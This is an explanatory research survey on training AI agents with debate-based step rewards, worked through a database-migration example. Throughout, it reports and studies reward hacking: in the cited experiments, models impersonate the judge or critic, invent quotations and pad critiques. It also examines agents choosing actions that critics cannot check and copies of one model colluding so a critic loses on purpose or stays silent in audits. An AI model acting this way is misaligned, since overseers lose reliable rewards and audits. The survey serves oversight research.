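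Free choice does not remove the incentive to please the judge, because before the debate begins a debater can pick the side the judge already likes. In favour of free choice, Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. However, when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, so a clear and relevant argument is a poor sign that the debater believes it.

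Letting debaters choose their own positions also allows both to be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tried this on coding and reasoning tasks and found that when both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible. In a debate over a single action, both debaters could recommend the migration and argue only about how much faster the query will run.

### Should the agent defend its own action?

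The main reason to let the agent defend its action is that it knows why it chose that action. For example, the agent may have tried adding an index to the orders table and found that the query was still slow. A separate defender that doesn't know about this test might concede when the critic claims that an index would be enough.

Using copies of the agent is also the easiest way to get equally capable debaters. Shah told Stein-Perlman that the debaters should ideally be about as capable as the system doing the task, and that designers will often want to use the same system for both.

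Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, gives a more surprising argument for letting an AI system choose what it defends, even if the system may be scheming against its overseers. He considers a system that defends answers rather than actions and has no opponent. He claims that this approach can work if the system is trained to produce the most convincing answers and justifications it can. Such a system picks a wrong answer only when it can make that answer more convincing than the right one. If the truth is usually easier to argue for, the judge can learn something from the system's choice that they couldn't learn if its side were assigned.

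Having to defend its own choices might improve an agent's actions in the same way. An agent that expects questions about cancelled orders has a reason to make the trigger handle those orders before it submits the script. Irving and colleagues similarly believe that constructing reasons and counterarguments is a good way to think, and that strong models might learn to do it internally.

All of this depends on good actions being easier to defend than bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if they aren't, letting the agent explain itself can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

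Research on answers shows that an unopposed defence can persuade a judge to accept a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues found that when a proposer defended its solution without a critic, the judge became more likely to agree whether or not the solution was correct. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a judge that believed a lone AI advocate about 90% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a lone advocate often misled human judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. A critic should reduce these effects, but a skilled defender may still outargue it.

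An agent trained on both its actions and its defences could also learn to choose actions because they are easy to defend. No experiment has tested this for agents. The possibility is inferred from Hubinger's remark, about debates over answers, that some positions may be harder to defend than others regardless of their truth, for example because the arguments for them have more parts.

Suppose the agent can either add an index, which cuts the query from eight seconds to five, or carry out a correct migration, which cuts it to less than one. The agent can defend the index in a sentence and wins approval 95% of the time. Defending the migration takes a long explanation of triggers and copying, and the agent wins approval 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the agent earns the most by always adding the index, although the shop would rather have the migration.

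This does little harm, and a cautious designer might even welcome it, since the index is easy to check and therefore easy to defend. The danger is an action that is easy to defend because the critic can't check it. For example, the agent could write a migration whose safety depends on thousands of lines of code, too many for the critic to examine in a short debate. If the judge approves whatever the critic fails to refute, this script may do better than both the index and the honest migration. An approved action earns the same reward whether the critic checked it and found no fault or was unable to check it.

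The research note *Debate with self play best of n optimization* raises a related concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, training with debate may make models more compelling faster than it makes them more accurate. Few researchers have used debate as a reward signal, so there is little evidence either way.

An agent can learn which actions a judge likes even if it never defends them, so keeping it silent will not eliminate the problem. If it does defend them, training can improve its skill at persuasion as well as its choice of action.

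### Limiting the agent's part in the debate

Designers can try to use the agent's knowledge without rewarding it for persuasion. For example, they can train a separate model to defend the action and give it the agent's notes, including the failed test of the index. The agent then isn't rewarded for arguing well. But its reward still depends on the verdict, which depends in turn on how well the defender argues, so the agent still gains by choosing actions that this defender can defend. The defender wins whenever the judge approves the action, whether or not the action is good. Overseers who rely on a prediction market face a similar problem.

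A frozen copy of the agent, used as its defender, would keep much of the agent's knowledge and skill. Since training no longer changes the copy, the two can't develop a private code together. The agent can still learn to steer the copy, though, as it learned to steer the frozen model that decided on loans. The copy will also fall behind as the agent improves. Designers could occasionally replace it with a newer one, but each new copy would have some of what the agent has learned about winning approval.

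The agent could also write its defence before it sees any criticism, so that it can't change its story to fit the objection. Committing to an answer in advance made a large difference in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues. With six pixels, the honest debater won 74.4% of the games when any wrong digit counted as a win for the dishonest debater, and 88.9% when the dishonest debater had to name its wrong digit in advance. With four pixels, the figure rose from 59.7% to 85.2%.

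For the migration, the debate's rules could require the agent to declare in advance how the script handles every kind of change that customers make during the copying. If the critic then mentioned cancellations, the agent couldn't claim that it had always meant to halt them for an hour. It would still have an incentive to make its opening statement as persuasive as possible. An honest agent would also be at a disadvantage if the critic raised a false objection that it hadn't addressed in its statement, because it couldn't reply.

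The simplest option is to have a critic but no defender. The critic argues for or against the script, and the judge reads the script and the critic's assessment. Elasky and colleagues tested this on answers rather than actions and found that it captured nearly all the benefit of the full debate, although they measured only verdicts and did not use them for training. The agent no longer earns reward through its speeches, but it can put a defence into the action itself, for instance by commenting in the script that the trigger covers all changes. If the critic wrongly claims that the script loses new orders, there is no defender to point to the trigger, and the judge may reject a good migration.

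Under a stricter rule, the agent could explain as much as it likes, but the judge would ignore anything it couldn't check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes such a rule for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Acceptance depends only on checks that the answer passes, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. In the migration, the agent could say where the trigger is, but the judge would give credit for this only after reading the trigger. Eloquence would help the agent much less, but the agent could still choose which checks to suggest. If it suggested only checks on new orders, a script that loses cancelled orders could pass them all.

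### Could copies of one model collude?

If the agent, the defender and the critic are copies of the same model, they are easy to match, but they may cooperate against the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that their debate experiments assume the debaters genuinely oppose each other, and that advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge. The participant in the MONA thread thought it would make sense for the debaters and the judge to be instances of the agent, unless this led them to collude.

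The usual reply is that the defender and critic can't gain by colluding because debate is zero-sum, but this leaves out the acting agent's reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for an approved action and 0 for a rejected one. Approval gives the agent 1, the defender 1 and the critic −1, for a total of 1. Rejection gives them 0, −1 and 1, for a total of 0. If they were three copies of the same model and cared about their combined reward, all three would want approval, and the critic would lose on purpose.

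Whether training encourages this depends on how designers assign credit. If they reinforce everything the three copies write according to the combined reward, the critic learns to lose. Reinforcing each copy only according to its own reward removes that incentive and teaches the critic to win, but it does not stop a model that already wants its copies to succeed. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debater strong enough to hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. They hope the other debater would win by exposing the attempt, which again requires an opponent that wants to do so.

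Collusion is more dangerous when debates guard against rare disasters than when they only supply rewards. Shah suggested that debaters trained this way could later audit suspicious actions while the agent is in use. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post replied that when the concern is a few catastrophic actions, such an audit is basically untrusted monitoring, in which one AI system that people can't fully trust watches another. A critic that deliberately loses a debate in training gives the agent one wrong reward, but if it does the same in an audit, it may let a catastrophic action through.

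The same exchange suggests a way to test for collusion. Designers can plant actions they know are dangerous, such as a script that deletes half the orders in a series of ordinary migrations, and see whether the critic objects. A critic that stays silent is either colluding or incompetent, and neither is acceptable. But a critic that recognises the planted scripts could object to those and stay silent about real dangers.

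Irving and colleagues would let each debater read the activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally) that the other produced earlier in the debate. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Hubinger's version of debate gives the models tools for inspecting each other's internals and rewards them for evidence of deception. He notes that training a model to find such evidence seems to require examples of deceptive models, which designers want to avoid producing. Either kind of access helps a critic that is trying to win, but a colluding critic can say nothing about what it finds.

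Some cooperation could be useful. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to a simple point that the judge can verify. In its experiments, this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average compared with debate. In the migration, the two sides might quickly agree that the decision depends only on whether the trigger covers existing orders. It is less clear what would make copies with a common interest in approval admit that they disagree.

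### Unequal debaters

Irving and colleagues say debate relies on opponents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Self-play partly solves this by giving both sides the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Two copies of a model can still have unequal tasks. The defender has to explain a script that the agent may have spent hours writing, while the critic has to find one missing line in it. The rules of the 2018 game help the critic by letting it win with a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, without answering the others. This rule is harder to apply when several weak pieces of evidence together make a strong case. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

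A copy may also overlook whatever the agent overlooked. If the agent forgot about cancellations because it doesn't understand how the shop handles them, a copy probably won't think of them either. In debates over answers, Elasky and colleagues found that the debater model was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them in all five pairings of debater and judge, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. But in two of those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the debate did not help.

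A stronger critic from another developer would have different blind spots and less reason to collude, but it might also win with false objections that the defender can't answer. For training, that is probably the better error because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, rewarding a bad answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. The same holds for actions up to a point, but an agent that almost never gets approval for useful migrations will stop proposing them.

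Balance at the start of training may not last. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and become vulnerable when one starts lying again. A critic that sees thousands of sound scripts could lose its skill in the same way. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles. In action debates, designers could also keep a stock of old, flawed actions for the critic to practise on.

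### Who speaks last?

Speaking second is often an advantage because the second speaker can answer the first. In the digit game with six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Without the commitment, the gap was larger, at 81.5% when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Carro and colleagues found the same advantage when language models took turns arguing, with the judge favouring the second speaker by a statistically significant margin in five of six model pairings.

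Having both sides speak at once removes this advantage, but it delays every reply by a round. In the migration debate, the critic first objects that the script loses new orders, and the defender answers with the trigger. If the debate has two simultaneous rounds, the defender doesn't mention the trigger until the second, and the critic can't respond. The judge would then approve the script unless the critic had already read the trigger and raised cancellations on its own. The sides would need a third round to reach the point they reached in four alternating statements.

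Irving and colleagues suggest two other remedies. The judge could read two debates, one in each order, and decide who did better overall, which doubles the reading. Or the judge could give graded scores and add a fixed bonus for the disadvantaged side, just as the second player in Go gets 6.5 extra points. Irving and colleagues don't know how to ask people for such scores.

For a single action, designers may prefer to keep some of the imbalance and give the critic the last word. A critic that can answer the final defence is less likely to leave a fatal flaw unmentioned, but the debate can then end with a false claim that nobody can correct. Designers can measure how much the order matters by running the same debates in both orders on actions whose quality they know.

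### A fresh debater for every statement

A defender that has made a false claim has a reason to keep defending it. For example, it might say early on that the trigger covers every change to an order. If the critic then asks about cancellations, admitting the mistake would lose the debate, so the defender may make up something else to cover it. Irving and colleagues consider a variant that removes this incentive by treating each step as a contest between a new pair of debaters. The judge decides which of the two made the better statement, so a defender gains nothing by protecting a lie told at an earlier step.

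If the variant were used when the acting agent defends its own choice, copies of the agent could contribute what it knows without sharing its stake in approval. A copy could win its round by admitting that the trigger is incomplete, even though the script then fails. This works only if the designers keep the copy's reward separate from the agent's.

However, the judge's task becomes harder. An amateur can count the score at the end of a game of Go but usually can't tell which moves were mistakes. Similarly, a judge might see who won the argument about the migration without being able to grade the third statement in it. Training many players against each other is also harder in theory than training two, and the most impressive self-play results available to Irving and colleagues came from two-sided, zero-sum games. Giving all the defenders the same score would turn the variant back into an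 ordinary debate and restore the reason to defend an earlier lie.

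## How does the judge's verdict become a reward for the step?

The acting agent learns from one number per action, however the designers divide the roles in the debate. The judge's verdict on the migration script may be "no", "probably not", or "worse than adding an index", and the designers have to convert it into a number. How they convert it affects how quickly the agent learns and sometimes which action it ends up preferring. No conversion can correct a wrong verdict, though, and training makes the agent more likely to propose actions the judge wrongly approves.

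### The training loop

For the shop's migration, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The agent has measured the slow query and proposes the script as its next action.
2. The defender and the critic argue about the script. They can see the agent's earlier steps but not what it will do afterwards.
3. The judge reads the debate and gives a verdict, for instance a 30% probability that the script is acceptable.
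4. A fixed rule converts the verdict into the step reward, here 0.3.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights using that reward alone.
6. The algorithm also adjusts the defender and the critic, each according to its own result in the debate.

If the agent is training on a copy of the database, it can run the script whatever the verdict was, and the loop starts again from the new state. In a common family of algorithms, called policy gradient methods, the adjustment to the agent is

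$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

$\theta$ stands for the agent's weights, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the step reward, and $b$ is the baseline that the reward is compared with. Training makes the action more likely if $R$ is above $b$ and less likely if $R$ is below it. The training is myopic because $R$ includes no reward from later steps.

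If the debate supplies only MONA's approval, designers have to put the approval and the instantaneous reward on a common scale, since adding "three seconds saved" to "30% acceptable" makes little sense. Farquhar and colleagues also allow the overseer to give one number covering both, which avoids the problem.

The debaters' rewards come from the same verdict as the agent's but serve a different purpose. With a 30% verdict, the defender might receive −0.4 and the critic 0.4. Their rewards always add up to zero, while the agent can earn a high reward at every step if its actions are good. The defender's reward also depends heavily on the script it has to defend, so a mediocre defender with sound scripts will win more often than a brilliant one with bad scripts. To train the defender's skill, designers can run several debates about the same script and compare the results, so that only the arguments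 differ.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used such comparisons to train a single model that both proposes and criticises. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. The proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic objects, and a judge votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The proposer's reward is the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

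One model is trained to argue both for and against a solution, but each update applies to a different piece of text. The algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several versions of that turn. It plays each debate to the end, then updates the model on the chosen turn only. If it picks the critique, the model learns which objections work against that solution, and its behavior as a proposer changes only indirectly, through the shared weights. Kenton and colleagues note that the two roles may still interfere with each other's learning, and that separate weights would double the memory needed.

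In a longer version, the proposer also answers the critic, and both of its turns receive the same reward. For an acting agent, this would weaken the separation between steps. The agent could learn to write a script that sets up a persuasive rebuttal, because the script's reward would depend on what the agent says two turns later. Designers would have to count the action and its defence as one step, and the judge would have to be able to assess both together.

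### From a verdict to a number

The table shows four kinds of verdict and a simple conversion for each, with one debater assigned to each side.

| The judge's verdict | The agent's reward | The debaters' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 or 0 | 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser |
| A probability $p$ that the action is acceptable | $p$ | $2p-1$ for the defender, $1-2p$ for the critic |
| A score $a$ between −1 and 1 | $a$ | $a$ for the defender, $-a$ for the critic |
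| A probability $p$ that action A is better than action B | A's score exceeds B's by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $2p-1$ for A's advocate, $1-2p$ for B's |

Rewarding the agent with the judge's yes-or-no verdict or with its probability of approval gives the same average reward, but single verdicts are noisier. If the judge would approve a script 75% of the time, the average is 0.75 either way. The standard deviation of one vote is about 0.43, and that of the average of eight independent votes is about 0.15. Averaging votes reduces the noise from the judge's varying verdicts on one transcript, but if the critic happened to miss the flaw in that debate, reducing the effect would require averaging over several debates.

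Taking the majority of many votes would change what the agent is trained to maximize. A script that convinces the judge 55% of the time would receive almost the same reward as one that convinces it 99% of the time, so the agent would have little incentive to improve the script.

A probability also measures how sure the judge is that an action is acceptable, rather than how much good the action does. That is why an agent rewarded for approval may prefer the modest index to the better migration. A graded score can take account of both. Suppose the judge values the index at 0.2, a correct migration at 0.8 and a migration that loses orders at −1. If the judge believes with probability $q$ that the migration is correct, its expected score is

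$$0.8q-(1-q)=1.8q-1$$

This exceeds 0.2 only when $q$ is above two thirds, so the agent has a reason to propose the migration only if it can make the migration safe enough to convince the judge.

The score from −1 to 1 comes from Irving and colleagues, who used it to rate a debater rather than an action. With assigned sides this makes no difference, because the defender's score can also serve as the script's score. If debaters choose their own positions, one may earn a high score by showing that the script is dangerous, and passing that score to the agent would reward it for proposing the dangerous script. The judge therefore has to rate the action separately from the debaters.

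When the verdict is a preference between two actions, a standard model (the Bradley–Terry model) treats each action as having a hidden score $s$, and relates the scores to the judge's choices by

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad s_A-s_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the judge prefers the index to the migration with 80% probability, the index scores higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A 50% preference gives a difference of zero, and a 99% preference gives about 4.6. A unanimous vote, such as eight out of eight, implies an infinite difference, so designers can cap the difference or add half a vote to each side. Adding half a vote turns 8–0 into 8.5–0.5, which gives a difference of about 2.8.

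Shah's procedure, quoted by Stein-Perlman, skips the scores and trains the model on the winning and losing outputs with a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO).

Kenton and colleagues tried a preference reward without a debate. The judge compared two solutions to the same mathematics problem, and the one it picked received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed solutions one at a time, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. The researchers had expected a correct solution to make an incorrect one look worse by comparison. The experiment was preliminary and tested answers rather than actions, and arguments for each candidate might have helped, but the result doesn't support the idea that comparison is safer in itself.

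### What a baseline changes

Designers may want the reward to express how much better an action is than doing nothing. Suppose the judge gives 0.5 to leaving the table alone, 0.7 to the index and 0.4 to the migration. With 0.5 as the baseline, these become 0, 0.2 and −0.1. The order is the same, and so is the action that training favours in the long run. For any $b$ that doesn't depend on the chosen action, the expected effect on the update is zero:

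$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The baseline reduces the noise in the updates. Without a baseline, a migration that earns 0.4 becomes more likely each time the agent proposes it, and only the larger updates in favor of the index correct this over many samples. With the baseline, the migration becomes less likely from the first sample. The rewards are also easier to interpret, since a negative reward means the shop would have been better off without the action.

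With a baseline alone, the agent will not learn to hold back when every option is bad. If it can choose only between scripts worth −0.6 and −0.3, training will move it towards the one worth −0.3. To learn to hold back, the agent must have doing nothing as an available action.

Before the agent proposes anything, the designers should also fix the baseline, which is the value of doing nothing. If the judge estimates it after the debate, the defender can raise the reward by making inaction look bad, for instance by claiming that the old table will fail within a week. The baseline then depends on the action and its defence, so the calculation above no longer applies.

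In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline, the value of doing nothing, from every reward can change the best strategy. An agent that receives 0.7 for each harmless step can increase its total reward by adding more harmless steps, and subtracting 0.7 from each reward removes that incentive. A myopic agent doesn't add up rewards across steps, so it doesn't need a baseline for this reason.

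### Why average accuracy does not settle what the agent learns

A judge's reported accuracy is usually an average over some set of proposals, but training changes which proposals the judge sees. Suppose the agent could take 200 different actions at some point in its task, 100 good and 100 bad, and is initially equally likely to propose any of them. The judge approves each good action 90% of the time and bad actions 10% of the time on average, so its verdicts are 90% accurate overall. But the judge always approves one bad action, perhaps a script with a reassuring comment about cancelled orders. It approves each of the other 99 bad actions about 9.1% of the time, which keeps the average at 10%.

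A simple model of training shows what happens next. If training rewards approval but also penalizes the agent for moving away from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta q(a)}$$

where $q(a)$ is the rate at which the judge approves action $a$, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards reward.

| Training strength $\beta$ | Share of good actions | Share of the bad action that always passes | Average reward | Correct verdicts |
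|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 90% |
| 10 | 97.3% | 2.6% | 0.90 | 88% |
| 50 | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0.96 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.4% |

At first, the ordinary bad actions nearly vanish and the agent mostly does good work. With more training, the one bad action replaces all the others because it earns a reward of 1, while a good action earns 0.9. The average reward rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

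A debate that improves average accuracy may not change this outcome. If a critic cut the approval rate of the 99 ordinary bad actions to 1% but missed the remaining one, accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%, and strong training would still lead the agent to that same bad action. If the critic instead cut the approval rate of that one action from 100% to 80%, average accuracy would barely change, but training would favour the good actions. The result depends on whether any bad action the agent can reach passes more often than the best good one.

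Random errors by the judge are much less harmful than errors tied to a particular action. In experiments without debate, Farquhar and colleagues found that agents could learn well even from noisy approval of their actions. Such noise averages out over many proposals, but an agent can learn to repeat an action that reliably fools the judge.

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, which tested debates about answers rather than actions, shows how an opponent can concentrate the judge's remaining errors. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits. In debates, its accuracy was much higher, but most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. Without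 that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. Fixing the rule might well have helped more than raising accuracy on the other digits.

The toy example unrealistically assumes that the judge and the critic stay the same, which counts against the agent. A critic that trains alongside the agent encounters the bad action more often as the agent comes to rely on it, and earns reward for exposing it. Training experiments are needed to find out how well this works.

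### Training on debate verdicts

Kenton and colleagues ran the most direct test described here so far, on answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Neither the model nor the judge saw the correct answers during training, and the researchers used them only to measure the results.

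In the comparison condition, the judge read the solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate condition, it also read a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. To get a rough upper bound on performance, the researchers trained another copy of the model directly on the correct answers.

| What the model trained on | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
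| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. That is only two percentage points, and the statistics somewhat understate the uncertainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak when the model trained with a critic. Without one, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth, much as in the toy example. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training without a critic.

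The model trained without a critic found crude ways to fool the judge. It declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone, and inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solutions the model wrote under debate did not show the same behaviour late in training, though they still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

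The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this kind of judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. Word limits prevented it, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In a debate about the migration, 100 words might be enough to point out the missing rule for cancelled orders, but probably not to trace a fault through several files.

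The reward formula mattered more than the critic's instructions. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. Since the critic received $1-r$ under both prompts, it learned the same behaviour. It rarely conceded, and it objected to the wording of problems when it found no real mistake. Preliminary versions that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. This is a discouraging sign for rewarding critics that agree, though the paper gives few details about those versions.

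The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, and it gives little evidence about a model that has learned to deceive.

A second experiment used a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. This judge lost accuracy quickly when it read only solutions, more slowly when it also read critiques, and most slowly when the proposer could reply to the critique. Training with the weak judge and a reply brought the model to nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. Debate can improve the reward even when the debaters don't behave honestly. In these debates, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer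 answered in capital letters and accused the critic of lying.

A capable critic is not enough if the judge doesn't respond to good arguments. To test whether the critic was limiting the method, Kenton and colleagues trained it with the correct answers. It learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

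Kenton and colleagues also discuss concurrent work with a similar design and a Qwen model. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differ partly because the problems in that work were easier, and the model could already solve most of them. Together, the two results suggest that debate training can improve a proposer even when the judge's verdicts become less reliable.

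*Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a research note about answers to coding, visual reasoning and formal proof tasks, imitates training without changing any weights. For each problem, its procedure samples 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge gives every branch a probability, and the procedure picks the solutions that score best. On the coding problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic reversed this effect.

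In these tests, a critic that only followed its prompt did about as well as one whose best critiques the procedure had selected. In training, however, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic. A likely reason is that the proposer has little chance to learn how to beat a fixed critic when the procedure only picks among 50 solutions, but plenty over thousands of updates, which is closer to how an acting agent is trained.

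In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about long passages. One copy (the prover) broke a claim about the answer into smaller claims, and the other (the estimator) gave each of these a probability of being true. A stronger model checked the last and simplest claim, and the rewards came from that model's labels rather than from a judge's reading of the debate. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to the labels, while reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers. But the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards in theory and what gradient-based training can find. They argue that scale alone does not explain the result, but with so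 small a model, it's hard to separate a flaw in the game from a lack of ability.

Earlier projects trained debaters but had no proposer to train on the verdicts. Anthropic (2023) described self-play debates before a judge trained on questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a variant of DPO to train debaters on reading questions. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. It became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, which is evidence that training for wins can make debates more informative, at least when the debaters have a text to quote.

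Some recent methods have "debate" or "disagreement" in their names but don't use a judge's verdict as the reward. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives a model a reward of 1 or −1 depending on whether its final answer matches the known one, and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) uses an automatic verifier to reward a model that argues with itself. These methods can teach a model to use criticism, but they need correct answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

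None of the experiments described here trained an acting agent step by step on debate verdicts. The setting of Kenton and colleagues comes closest, because solving a mathematics problem is in effect a one-step task in which the model proposes one solution and receives one reward. But their judge never had to estimate how an action would affect later steps, and each problem had one correct answer.

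### The cost of a debate for every step

One practical obstacle to such an experiment is the number of debates. Debating each of the trillion actions in Kokotajlo's sketch would take $10^{16}$ tokens in total, a thousand times what the agent writes. Training on debates can also be slow. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model took longer to reach its peak because only about half of each batch trained the proposer and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable. The best-of-n research note only imitated training, but it still needed about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost around $500 for a single question.

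Irving and colleagues propose to save human time by training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and having it read the debates in the person's place. They expect this model to need less data than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Designers can check the model by showing the same debates to a person. Using it does not reduce the $10^{16}$ tokens, because every action still gets a debate.

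To avoid running the debates, we need a predictor that guesses the verdict from the action alone. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested something close to this, in which MONA's approval model learns from a debate judge's scores. But the predictor has no critic to help it. If nothing in the migration script hints that cancelled orders are missing, the predictor may approve the script even though a debate would have exposed the fault, and the agent then learns to exploit the predictor instead of the judge.

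Designers could also run debates on a random sample of steps and update the agent only on those. Debating one step in a thousand reduces the debates to $10^{13}$ tokens, as many as the agent writes. The agent's incentives stay the same as long as it can't tell which steps will be picked, but it learns from far fewer of its actions. A rare bad action may also go undebated for a long time.

A sample can be combined with a predictor so that the debate still sets the target. Suppose the predictor gives every step a cheap score $\hat r$, and each step has a chance $f$ of a debate, which gives the score $r$. The agent's reward is $\hat r$ for a step without a debate, and for a step with one it is

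$$\hat r+\frac{r-\hat r}{f}$$

On average this reward equals $r$, whatever mistakes the predictor makes, but it is noisy. If the predictor gives 1 to a script that a debate would give 0, and one step in a thousand gets a debate, the agent receives 1 on average 999 times out of 1,000 and −999 the other time. Few training runs could use such a reward directly, so either the predictor has to be good already or designers have to run debates on a larger share of the steps. Nobody has tried this for debates over actions.

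Debating only suspicious steps seems more efficient. If a filter that needs little compute flags 1% of the trillion actions, the debates take $10^{14}$ tokens, ten times the agent's own output. But the critic then never reviews the unflagged steps, and an agent that receives ordinary approval for them will learn to make its bad actions look routine. A table deletion in the middle of a standard migration, for example, may look very routine. Also debating a small random sample of unflagged steps would limit this problem and let the designers estimate how much the filter misses.

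If Shah is right that weak agents need no debate, designers can avoid the expense until an agent's work is too hard for an ordinary overseer to judge. To find out when that happens, they could have the same 1,000 steps judged with and without a debate and compare the verdicts. Even if the verdicts differ on only ten steps, the debates may be worthwhile, because those ten could include the action that the agent is learning to exploit.

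## Does a debate help a judge assess one proposal correctly?

To measure whether debates improve verdicts, researchers need proposals whose quality they know and the judge does not. So far they have used answers rather than actions, because many questions come with an answer key. Elasky and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a debate over one action. Their judge reads a single proposal and decides whether it is right, while in most other experiments the judge chooses between two answers.

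### Judging one visible solution

The proposals were solutions to 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution counted as correct if every cell was right. Each of the five pairings used a stronger model as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model as judge. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution, so the debaters had no secret evidence.

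The main comparison was with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and no critic responds. Both conditions used the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the critic.

Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 75% accurate but useless as a source of reward. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives correct and wrong solutions equal weight. For each class, the F1 score is

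$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

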